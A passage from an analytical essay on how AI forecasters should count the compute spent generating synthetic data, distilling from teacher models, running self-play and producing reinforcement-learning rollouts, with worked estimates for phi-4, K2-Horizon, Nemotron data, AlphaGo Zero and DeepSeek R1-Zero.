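If r stays the same, the last two terms cancel. For example, if every developer used as much compute to generate data as to train on it, total compute would be twice direct compute, but both would grow at the same rate. A forecaster could use either measure, as long as the past data and the projection used the same one.

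If r rises, counting only direct compute understates the growth in total compute. Suppose direct compute grows fourfold a year for three years while r rises from 0.1 to 1. Direct compute then grows 64-fold, while the total grows by 64 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 116-fold, which is 4.9-fold a year. Generation compute would have to grow about 8.6-fold a year for this to happen.

Counting generation compute affects the growth rate only through the change in 1 + r, so a large relative rise in a small r has little effect. If r went from 0.01 to 0.1 over the same three years, also a tenfold rise, the total would grow 4.1-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Forecasters can ignore generation compute until it is a noticeable fraction of training compute.

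Any growth in compute that a forecast leaves out shows up as algorithmic progress instead. Researchers often describe progress with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same capability. Researchers don't observe this gain directly, so they estimate it from the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, and usually call it algorithmic progress.

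To see what happens to r, suppose that methods become, say, three times as efficient each year, and that a FLOP of generation is worth as much as a FLOP of training. In the example above, effective compute grows by 4.9 × 3, or about 14.6-fold a year. A forecaster who sees only the fourfold growth in direct compute divides 14.6 by 4 and concludes that algorithms improve 3.7-fold a year. Over three years, the forecaster estimates a 49-fold gain when the real one is 27-fold.

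Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same mechanism for distillation and synthetic data, where the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. On those figures alone, DistilBERT's training looks more than thirty times as efficient, but BERT had to be trained before it could be distilled.

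Some writers prefer to split up the remainder. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, proposes modeling compute, algorithms and data separately, because much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also puts distillation and data improvements in a separate category. Separating out data makes the label more accurate, but it does not show how much of the improvement in data came from using more compute to produce it.

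Leaving out generation compute can also distort the estimated effect of compute on capability. Developers mostly use large teachers to train small students, so the models with the least direct compute tend to have had the most help from teachers. They score better than their direct compute would suggest, which makes a line fitted to scores against direct compute too flat. The forecaster would then underestimate how much a developer gains by making a run ten times larger.

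The forecast is still right if 1 + r keeps growing at the same rate, because the forecaster then underestimates compute and overestimates algorithmic progress by the same factor, and the two errors cancel in the product. In the example, r would have to rise from 1 to about 2.6 over the next three years, at which point generation would make up almost three-quarters of the total.

If r instead stopped rising at 1, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year from then on, while the forecaster still expected 14.6-fold. After three years the forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.8. Effective compute growing 12-fold a year increases by that factor in about three months, so the forecaster would expect a given capability about three months early. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI's newsletter gives an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold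 a year.

The error grows when someone uses the two estimates separately. Suppose a chip shortage or a treaty held all compute at its present level, and a forecaster assumed that algorithmic progress would continue at its measured rate. Part of that measured rate was growth in generation, which also needs chips. The forecaster would expect a 49-fold gain over three years, but the actual gain would be 27-fold and would take another six and a half months to reach 49-fold. Forecasts about pauses, export controls or automated AI research separate compute from algorithms in this way, so counting generation would improve them the most.

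Distilled models cause another problem that no value of r will fix. Epoch AI points out that the concept of effective compute only partly works for them. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a developer match it with less compute, but not surpass it with 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who estimates an efficiency gain from small distilled models and multiplies the compute of the next frontier run by it will overestimate how capable the resulting model will be. It is safer to leave distilled models out of the fit, or to fit them separately.

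### Arguments for and against counting generation

The simplest reason to count generation is that it helps make models capable. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model trained on the synthetic SYNTH corpus beat models of the same size trained on ordinary text by 11 to 17 points. But people who write textbooks also make models more capable, and no one converts their working hours into FLOP. The reply is that forecasters use compute because they can predict the supply of chips, which generation uses and textbook writing does not.

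A second reason is that developers can move compute from training to generation, which lowers the count of direct training compute but not necessarily the total compute used. They have a motive to do this where a legal threshold applies. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that use less of whatever the regulator counts.

They also worry that counting too much could discourage methods that use a lot of compute now but would prove valuable later. That is a reasonable concern for a regulator, but a forecaster's count doesn't change anyone's incentives, and developers also move compute for ordinary commercial reasons, such as wanting a small model that is cheap to run.

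Erben and colleagues argue against counting the compute used to generate text because the text is reusable, like any other dataset. Reuse is common. SYNTH's developers used the corpus for four models, with between 56 million and 13 billion parameters, before anyone else downloaded it. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy used in distillation, the teacher model answered each set of prompts once, and the researchers used the answers for student models of several sizes.

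But a pretrained base model is also reusable, and nearly every convention counts the compute used to train it. Reuse is a reason to divide the compute among the models that benefit from it, which requires an attribution rule, but not a reason to exclude it. Reuse hardly matters for predicting one model's abilities, because a model learns as much from data that other models have also trained on.

The practical objection is harder to answer. A forecaster cannot look up the size of a closed teacher model, or how many attempts it made for each one the developer kept. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models to give preferred answers, used the outputs of 17 models, and Erben and colleagues note that the compute behind many of them is secret. Even with complete records, they add, nobody knows how to work out how much of a student model's improvement came from each teacher's training.

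Developers who run their own teachers don't have this difficulty. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models that work out which person or place a name refers to, uses a single formula to add up the compute for training, the teacher's scoring of each text and the model's own generated answers. Outsiders can still give a range for closed teachers. If r is probably between 0.03 and 0.3, the total is between 1.03 and 1.3 times the direct figure, which is more precise than many published estimates of direct compute. Leaving generation out assumes that r is zero, which is certainly wrong for a model trained on generated text.

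Counting chip-hours may also treat bought and home-made data differently. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 3,500 H100-hours on the researchers' own chips for producing tasks and practice environments, plus $2,800 in fees for closed models used over the internet. A chip-hour total would include the H100-hours but leave out the compute used by the closed models, so a company could lower its figure by buying data it used to make.

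Both can at least be expressed in chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, $2,800 would pay for about 930 to 1,870 hours. The seller probably used fewer, because the price also has to cover other costs and any profit. Excluding generation compute also treats the two kinds of data unequally, because hardware-based estimates often include the compute for home-made data by accident.

The last of these objections is double counting. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) shows how easily it could happen. The researchers saved 239,592 answers that a mathematics teacher model generated during reinforcement learning, and later used them to train student models. This avoided a separate pass to generate 96,000 new answers. The compute used to generate the saved answers is already part of the teacher's direct training compute, since the teacher learned from them. If the students' totals include it too,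 the same operations are counted more than once.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the forecaster does with the totals. Someone adding up the compute of a whole company or industry must count each operation only once. For example, if a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu include the base model's training once in the company's total. Someone predicting what each model can do may let the totals overlap, just as two models built on one base can each include that base's compute.

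### When a FLOP of generation is worth more or less

The arithmetic so far has given generation and training compute equal weight, but there is no good reason to expect them to contribute equally to capability. A teacher model with 30 billion parameters uses ten times as much compute per token as one with 3 billion, but its text may be little better. *It's All Training* cites a finding from the BeyondWeb project that the benefit of using larger models to rewrite web text diminishes beyond about 3 billion parameters. In that case, most of the larger teacher's compute raises the total without improving the student much. In other cases, a small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model something that more web text would not.

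Direct training compute has the same defect. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same base model and then received extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as further pre-training. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of the training. Even so, reasoning training clearly improved the score far more per FLOP than further pre-training would have.

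A forecaster can make the assumption explicit by giving generation a weight, w:

weighted compute = D × (1 + w × r)

In the example where direct compute grows fourfold a year and r rises from 0.1 to 1, a weight w of 0.3 gives growth of 4.3-fold a year, a weight of 1 gives 4.9-fold, and a weight of 3 gives 5.8-fold. Leaving generation out is the same as setting w to zero. If w changes, because teachers improve or developers learn to pick better samples, the growth rate changes even if r stays constant.

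The weight also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For a question about money, w should be the price of a generation FLOP relative to a training FLOP. This is usually above 1 because chips tend to run at lower utilisation when they generate text. *RODS* (2026), a method that writes new exercises for a model while it trains, used eight A100 chips for generation and another eight for training over the same 56 hours. Each group used 448 GPU-hours, so generation and training cost about the same, assuming the same price per chip-hour, but the generating group performed fewer FLOP.

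For a question about capability, w has to come from experiments that vary the amount of generation and measure the result. Until a forecaster has such a value, the direct figure and r are more useful reported separately than as one total, because anyone who later learns a better weight can recompute the total.

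## Measuring the compute of text generated by language models

To estimate the generation ratio, r, for a model trained on a teacher's text, a forecaster needs to know the teacher's size and how many tokens it processed. If a developer saves the text and trains on it later, the basic formula is

generation compute ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens processed ÷ share of outputs kept

The factor of 2 is the number of FLOP a forward pass takes per parameter. The tokens processed are all the tokens the teacher reads or writes to produce the texts the developer keeps. Dividing by the share kept adds the compute used for the texts the developer throws away.

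Suppose a teacher model with 30 billion active parameters reads a web page of 1,000 tokens and rewrites it in another 1,000. This takes 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 2,000, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps 80% of the rewritten pages, the rewriting takes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per page kept.

### Prompts, hidden reasoning and graders

A more detailed version separates the kinds of token:

FLOP per kept text ≈ [2 × N_T × (p + h + w) + 2 × N_G × g] ÷ s

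N_T is the teacher's active parameter count, p is the number of tokens in the prompt, h is the number of any hidden reasoning tokens, and w is the number of tokens in the finished text. N_G is the active parameter count of a model that grades or filters the texts, g is the number of tokens it processes for each text, and s is the share of texts kept.

The student model usually isn't trained on the prompt, so p can't be inferred from the size of the training set. When a teacher model rewrites pages at about their original length, processing the originals doubles the compute. If it processes a 10,000-token chapter to write one 500-token exercise, the total is 21 times the compute of the writing alone. Developers can reduce this by requesting many exercises at once, or by storing the results of processing the chapter and reusing them. In both cases p is the length of the chapter divided by the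 number of exercises.

Storage matters even more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each step ends with a transcript of 50,000 tokens. The model processes each token once if earlier results are stored, but it processes about 1.3 million tokens in total if it reprocesses the whole transcript at every step.

The formula also ignores the compute used by attention, which becomes large for very long prompts. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 uses almost 40. A tenfold increase in length raises the estimated energy about sixteenfold. The estimate assumes a standard form of attention, and some newer models probably use forms that need less compute.

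Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before its answer and that the user doesn't see. In an informal test of five questions, described in the same Epoch AI article, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 540 tokens per question on average, while o1, a reasoning model, wrote 1,392. If a developer saved only o1's final answers, and they were about as long as GPT-4o's, an estimate based on the saved text would be too low by a factor of 2.6. Five questions are too few for a reliable multiplier, and harder questions may need much more reasoning. If the developer also trains the student on the reasoning, those tokens are already in the dataset and h should be zero.

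The compute needed for grading depends heavily on which model does it. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering web pages for phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, with small classifiers trained on about a million labels from a language model. If the labelling model had 200 billion active parameters and read 1,000 tokens for each label, the labels took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same model would have needed 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 60% of phi-4's pre-training compute, to read all 1.3 trillion tokens of web text that phi-4 was trained on. That total excludes the pages the classifiers rejected, which the model would also have had to read.

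### Discarded samples

The share of outputs kept can change an estimate more than any other input. For example, a student model with 10 billion parameters uses 6 × 10²² FLOP of direct training compute to train on one trillion tokens. Only 2% of those tokens, or 20 billion, come from a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters. The table shows the compute needed to generate them, excluding prompts and graders.

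| Share of outputs kept | Tokens the teacher writes | Generation compute | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 billion | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07 |
| One in ten | 200 billion | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 0.67 |
| One in a hundred | 2 trillion | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.7 |

The training set is the same size in every row. A forecaster could ignore generation in the first row, but in the last row generation takes almost seven times as much compute as training.

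The compute used to generate discarded samples belongs in the total, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines, because those samples can help determine what goes into the training data. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They threw out questions where every answer agreed, since those were too easy, and questions where the answers were entirely inconsistent, since those were too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, they used the most common answer in place of a known correct one. The other answers helped them filter the questions and identify the most common answer, even if no model ever trained on them.

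Erben and colleagues object that rejection rates vary too much for a standard compute figure per example. A developer can still measure its own generation compute by logging all the tokens its teacher model processes, including those for examples that are later rejected. An outsider who doesn't know the rejection rate has to use a range, and the table shows how wide that range can be.

Developers can discard almost all the text they generate and still use little compute to generate it, though. In one stage of phi-4's post-training, the developers looked for single tokens that strongly affected whether an answer would be correct, and trained the model to prefer the better token. To measure a token's effect, they had a model finish the answer many times from that point. One illustration in the phi-4 report uses 529 completions for each token. Almost none of this text would end up in the training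 data, which consisted of about 250,000 pairs of single tokens, each pair with the text leading up to it. If each pair took 2,000 completions of 300 tokens, generated by phi-4 itself, the total would be 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of phi-4's pre-training compute.

### When generation takes more compute than training

Generation outweighs training when

2 × teacher size × tokens processed > 6 × student size × tokens trained on

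The two token counts usually differ. A student may train mostly on ordinary text, and it may pass over the generated text several times, which adds to training compute but not to generation compute. Suppose the student trains on D tokens in total, of which a share f is synthetic, and makes e passes over the synthetic part. The developer then needs only f × D ÷ e different synthetic tokens. If the teacher processes m tokens for each one kept, including prompts, hidden reasoning and discarded samples, the ratio without graders is

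r ≈ (N_T × f × m) ÷ (3 × N_S × e)

where N_S is the student's active parameters. For the student trained on rewritten web pages, this gives 1.7 × 0.5 ÷ (3 × 1.2), or 0.24, as before.

Generation takes more compute than training when the teacher is more than three times the student's size, if all the text is synthetic, the student trains on it once, and the teacher processes no other text. With four passes over the data, that threshold rises to twelve times. If the teacher also has to process a page as long as each text it generates, m is 2 and the threshold halves to six times. Keeping only one text in ten makes m at least 10, so generation can take more compute than training even when the teacher is smaller than the student.

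Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that synthetic data lets developers use more compute per training token without making the model larger. Under the formula, a small student trained on heavily filtered text from a large teacher can have modest direct training compute and a generation ratio well above 1.

### Phi-4

Epoch AI doesn't show how it calculated its figure of about 25% for phi-4, but a forecaster can come close to it from published numbers. Microsoft pre-trained phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

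The phi-4 report gives two counts of the synthetic text. Abdin and colleagues put the total at about 400 billion tokens, but their table of the training mix lists 290 billion tokens of rewritten web pages and 290 billion of other synthetic text, or 580 billion together. Some of the 820 billion tokens of code were also synthetic, but the table doesn't list those separately.

They name GPT-4o as the teacher, and OpenAI has not published its size. Erdil estimated it from the price and speed of OpenAI's service. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, cost $30 and reached at most about 55 tokens per second. Erdil used a model of how fast and cheaply chips can run networks of different sizes, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of the original GPT-4, or around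 200 billion parameters. He warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

If all 200 billion parameters were active, generating 580 billion tokens took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5.8 × 10¹¹), or 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 28% of pre-training compute, close to Epoch AI's figure. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o is most likely a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its energy estimate assumed 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high figure based on a quarter of 400 billion being active. A quarter of 200 billion would be 50 billion. The table gives generation compute as a percentage of pre-training compute for each combination.

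| Synthetic tokens | 50 billion active | 100 billion active | 200 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 580 billion | 7% | 14% | 28% |

All of these estimates are too low in one respect, because they count only the tokens that Microsoft kept. Microsoft built its synthetic data with several rounds of prompting, in which a model rewrote passages as exercises or discussions and in some cases criticised and improved its own first draft. A teacher that reads a passage, drafts a text of the same length and then writes a new version processes at least three tokens for each one kept. For a teacher with 50 billion active parameters and 580 billion kept tokens, generation would then use 21% as much compute as pre-training.

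So 25% is a reasonable central estimate, but it may be right only because the error of entering too many active parameters cancels the error of leaving out the prompts and drafts. The inputs above give a range from about 5% (the smallest teacher with no extra tokens) to 83% (the largest teacher with three tokens processed for each one kept).

Phi-4 also shows how much repetition affects estimates of generation compute. Synthetic text made up 55% of its training tokens, or 5.5 trillion, but these came from 580 billion different tokens, each used between 5 and 14 times. If Microsoft had generated a fresh token every time, with all 200 billion of the generating model's parameters active, generation would have taken 2.6 times as much compute as pre-training. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a reported share of synthetic data counts repeats. Such repetition may be common, because Abdin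 and colleagues found in smaller experiments that extra passes over synthetic text helped more than fresh web pages.

### Open models since phi-4

Since Epoch AI published its figure for phi-4 in October 2025, at least one developer has generated far more text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, November 2026) describes six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, about 17 times phi-4's 580 billion. Four of the models were pre-trained on the same collection of 22 trillion tokens, and the largest on 15.1 trillion.

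The teachers' size is the missing input, so the table gives ratios for two assumed sizes, 3 billion and 30 billion active parameters. Generation would take 6 × 10²² FLOP at the smaller size and 6 × 10²³ at the larger. The ratios are based on the assumption that each model used all the synthetic text, and they exclude compute for prompts and discarded samples.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute | Ratio with a 3-billion teacher | Ratio with a 30-billion teacher |
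|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.03 | 0.28 |

(The published counts of active parameters leave out the output layer, which would raise the training compute of the 3.7B model by about a sixth and that of the larger models by less.)

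With the larger teacher, the flagship model would have about the same ratio as phi-4, and generation would take about as much compute as pre-training, or more, for two of the smaller models. With the smaller teacher, generation would take little compute relative to pre-training for all of the models. The ratio also varies about ninefold between models that share the same data, because generating the data takes a fixed amount of compute while training compute depends on the student. A total for the developer should count the 10 trillion tokens only once, which would put r for all six models together between about 0.007 and 0.07.

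Datasets from NVIDIA's Nemotron family are easier to assess because other developers have recorded which model generated them. The data table in *KORMo* (2025), a paper on an open Korean–English model, lists 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in the Nemotron-CC collection, generated by the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct. Generating them took about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. KORMo's developers used one trillion of those tokens, which took 2.4 × 10²² FLOP to generate, out of about 3.5 trillion for pre-training. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained once on all the pre-training data, the ratio of generation compute to training compute would be 0.12, or 0.23 if generation also included processing original pages as long as the rewritten ones.

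The 900 billion tokens that KORMo's developers left out differ from rejected samples. If the developers chose the trillion they used at random, the rest contributed nothing to their model, and a capability forecast should not count the compute used to generate it. The whole 4.6 × 10²² FLOP would count if they had graded all 1.9 trillion tokens and kept the best.

Such estimates aren't possible for many prominent models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, lists Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2, LongCat and MiniMax M2 as models whose reinforcement learning for agent tasks relied mainly on synthetic data. The paper says their developers released neither the datasets nor detailed accounts of how they made them.

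### When models write whole environments

Even a published token count would leave out much of the compute used to produce Kimi K2's data. Epoch AI reports that Moonshot AI, Kimi K2's developer, used models to generate entire practice environments for post-training, including tool descriptions, tasks and rubrics for judging the results. Such an environment may be only a few pages of text, and the model being trained learns from attempts to complete the tasks in it.

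Suppose a teacher model with 30 billion active parameters writes a 2,000-token environment, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The student then makes 500 attempts at the task. In each attempt, the same teacher generates 1,000 tokens playing a customer, then reads 10,000 tokens to grade the result. Over all 500 attempts, this adds 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 2,750 times the compute used to write the environment. The student's forward passes during reinforcement learning use additional compute, which needs to be counted separately.

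Two other kinds of work aren't visible in the finished set of environments. A developer has to test whether each generated task is solvable and not too easy, usually by letting models try it, and discards the tasks that fail. These trials count as generation compute for the same reason that rejected answers do. Environments also run ordinary software, such as web browsers and test programs, often on processors that do few floating-point operations. Running this software adds almost nothing to a FLOP count, even when it takes considerable time and money.

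A forecaster with access to a developer's records should therefore start with logs of what each model processed and count tokens by model and purpose (writing environments, simulating users, grading, testing tasks). Without the logs, a forecaster can't estimate compute well from the number of environments, because compute depends far more on the number of attempts per environment.

### Where estimates go wrong

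Developers often describe a teacher model too vaguely for readers to tell its size. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 10 trillion tokens, refers to a "lightweight language model" that rephrased Korean web pages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model's successor, attributes the new synthetic data to "stronger open-source models" and the company's own models. Open models vary greatly in how much compute they use. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, so Llama takes about eleven times as much compute to write the same text.

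Model names can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, and a forecaster who used that number would overestimate generation compute by a factor of 18. The ratio of total to active parameters varies too much between models for a standard correction to work. It is only about 3.6 for Mixtral, an earlier open model from Mistral. It is especially easy to use the total by mistake for closed teacher models, because methods like Erdil's estimate total size.

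Low utilisation causes errors when a forecaster works from chip-hours instead of tokens. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for generation at roughly 10%, so a chip-hour of generation performs about a quarter as many FLOP as a chip-hour of training at 40% utilisation. For SYNTH, this adjustment would lower the ratio of generation to training from more than 4 in chip-hours to more than about 1 in FLOP.

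But this adjustment may be too large. The 10% figure describes services that answer people quickly, while a developer producing a dataset overnight can let the teacher model respond more slowly so that it handles more requests at once. Estimators who start from tokens and parameters avoid this problem unless they want an answer in chip-hours or dollars. In those units, a FLOP of generation may take several times as much as a FLOP of training, and the generation behind phi-4's 25% could have taken about as many chip-hours as its pre-training.

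When they have no other data, forecasters sometimes infer compute from a model's API price. This works best for open models, because anyone can offer them and competition keeps profits low. Epoch AI calculated that a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost 22 cents at full utilisation and a chip price of $2 an hour, but sellers charged $3.50 on average. At that price, a dollar buys about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

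Applying the same rate to GPT-4o probably overestimates its compute. At $10 per million tokens, each token would take 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP, which implies about 1.2 trillion active parameters, six times Erdil's estimate of the model's total size. The phi-4 calculation would then put generation compute at more than 1.6 times pre-training compute, instead of 28% of it. A likely reason is that OpenAI charged a much higher markup than companies selling access to open models. Epoch AI also warns that a company may have different profit margins on different models, and that it can serve a model more cheaply by running it more slowly. Prices can suggest which of two closed teacher models is larger, but a FLOP figure derived from them is more likely to be too high than too low.

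## Measuring self-play, rollouts and physics simulation

A teacher model usually finishes writing its text before the student starts training, but in reinforcement learning, a model produces training data while it trains. It attempts a task, the developer updates its weights on the results, and the updated model makes the next attempts. Depending on the task, producing this data can take a tiny fraction of the compute used for the updates or several hundred times as much.

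### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in 2017 without any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program also runs a tree search, which explores how the game might continue:

1. The search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
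2. The network evaluates that position in one forward pass.
3. The search uses the result to revise its estimate of every move on the path.
4. After 1,600 repetitions, the program chooses a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.

Each position then becomes a training example. The network learns to predict how often the search tried each move and who won the game. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training on those moves improves the network, which improves the next search.

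By the estimate that Erben and colleagues give, the search took about 540 times as much compute per move as training on the result (5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP against 10¹¹). The number of repetitions explains this ratio. Dividing 5.4 × 10¹³ by 1,600 gives 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per forward pass, and training takes about three times as much as a forward pass. For any program of this kind,

self-play compute ÷ update compute ≈ positions evaluated per move ÷ (3 × times each move is trained on)

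DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions in total. That is close to the number of moves it played, so it trained on each move about once. Its successor, AlphaZero, evaluated 800 positions per move. If it also trained on each move once, its ratio of self-play compute to training compute would be about 270.

Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data but count AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, arguing that the positions would lose much of their value for training a different model. That seems less true of the last games, since a new network could learn a lot from strong play. But AlphaGo Zero could not have played those games without first learning from millions of weaker ones, so a forecaster who wants to know how much compute it took to reach that level has to count them all.

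### How Epoch AI records self-play

A 2018 blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, cites DeepMind's figure of 29 million self-play games and estimates 211 moves per game, which gives about 6.1 billion moves. At the per-move figures above, the search took 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the updates took 6.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI has published figures that match each of these. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP. But Epoch AI's table of training hardware, as of August 2026, gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, at least 150 times less. The table has no explanation of what this figure covers, but the figure is within 10% of the estimate for updates alone.

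A likely reason is that Epoch AI has allowed two methods of calculating training compute. According to a 2024 copy of its *Epoch Database Guide*, staff use either GPU-hours or gradient updates. The two methods should give similar results for language-model pre-training, but only GPU-hours can include the compute a self-play program uses to play its games.

The choice would make a trend line through the largest models' compute look quite different. The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is a tenth of the table's 6.6 × 10²¹ for GNMT, a translation model Google published a year earlier. The higher figure, 3.3 × 10²³, is 50 times GNMT's, and no model in the table matched it until GPT-3 in 2020.

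AlphaZero's entry has the same problem. The table gives 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP next to a count of 5,064 chips. Nearly all of those chips played games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts AlphaZero's main run at about 41 chip-years on 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The first generation of these chips peaked at 9.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so 41 chip-years could deliver up to 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Even at 1% utilisation, the chips would have performed about ten times as many operations as the table lists. (They used 8-bit integers, so strictly speaking these weren't floating-point operations. Epoch AI reports integer operations for some older models.)

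Forecasters who use the database for game-playing or robotics models should therefore check the notes on each estimate. In March 2026, the field list on DataHub, a site that republishes the data, included a column for those notes. It also had a separate column, limited to frontier models, for compute used in distillation or synthetic data, but none for self-play or simulation.

Counting only updates, and leaving out self-play, would also miss most of the reduction in self-play compute achieved by Wu's Go program, KataGo. KataGo needed about a fifth of the self-play compute of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, to reach the level of a strong professional, and between 1/30 and 1/100 as much to reach a moderate to strong amateur level.

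Developers can also do without the search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that learns from a store of past games and doesn't search during training. It reached roughly the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven GPUs, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. If those GPUs were as fast as V100s and ran at 30% utilisation, the total was about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player, so the comparison doesn't show that search wastes compute. But forecasters can't apply a ratio of 540 to self-play in general, because with one forward pass per move the ratio is at most a third, and it is lower if the program trains on each move several times.

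### Rollouts in language models

In each step of reinforcement learning for a language model, the model generates several attempts at each problem in a batch, a program or another model grades them, and the developer updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and updating the weights takes 6.

Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems and writes 8,000 tokens per attempt, or 8.2 million tokens in total. The table shows the compute for one step in two versions. In the first, a short program checks the answers. In the second, a model of the same size reads and grades every attempt, and a frozen copy of the starting model also processes every attempt so that the developer can limit how far the new model drifts from it.

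| Part of the step | Program checks answers | Model grades, with a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (25%) | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (17%) |
| Grading | almost none | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (17%) |
| Frozen copy | none | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (17%) |
| Updates | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (75%) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (50%) |

Rollouts are a much smaller share here than in AlphaGo Zero because the model makes one forward pass per token instead of 1,600 per move. The share rises when the developer discards attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, comparing them teaches the model nothing about which approach is better, and a developer may drop the whole group. With a program as the grader,

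rollout share = 2 ÷ (2 + 6 × share of attempts trained on × passes over them)

If the developer trains once on a quarter of the attempts, rollouts take 57% of the FLOP.

Rollouts take a larger share of chip time than of compute, because chips run at low utilisation when generating text. If utilisation is 10% for rollouts and 40% for updates, rollouts take 57% of chip time when the developer trains on every attempt, and 84% when it trains on a quarter of them.

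Developers rarely publish this split. *RODS*, the 2026 method that writes new exercises during training, is one exception. Half of its GPU-hours went to generation, although that share may include writing the exercises as well as attempting them.

Published figures more often cover reinforcement learning as a whole. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used one-fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training, but didn't say how much of that went to rollouts. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

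One-fifth also looks too high. DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* (September 2025) reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken about 2.7 million, so reinforcement learning added less than 4%. In FLOP, pre-training took 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. At the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 101,000 chip-hours would give 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of that. At a more realistic 20% utilisation, the share is about 2%. (The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but that would not close the gap at realistic utilisation.)

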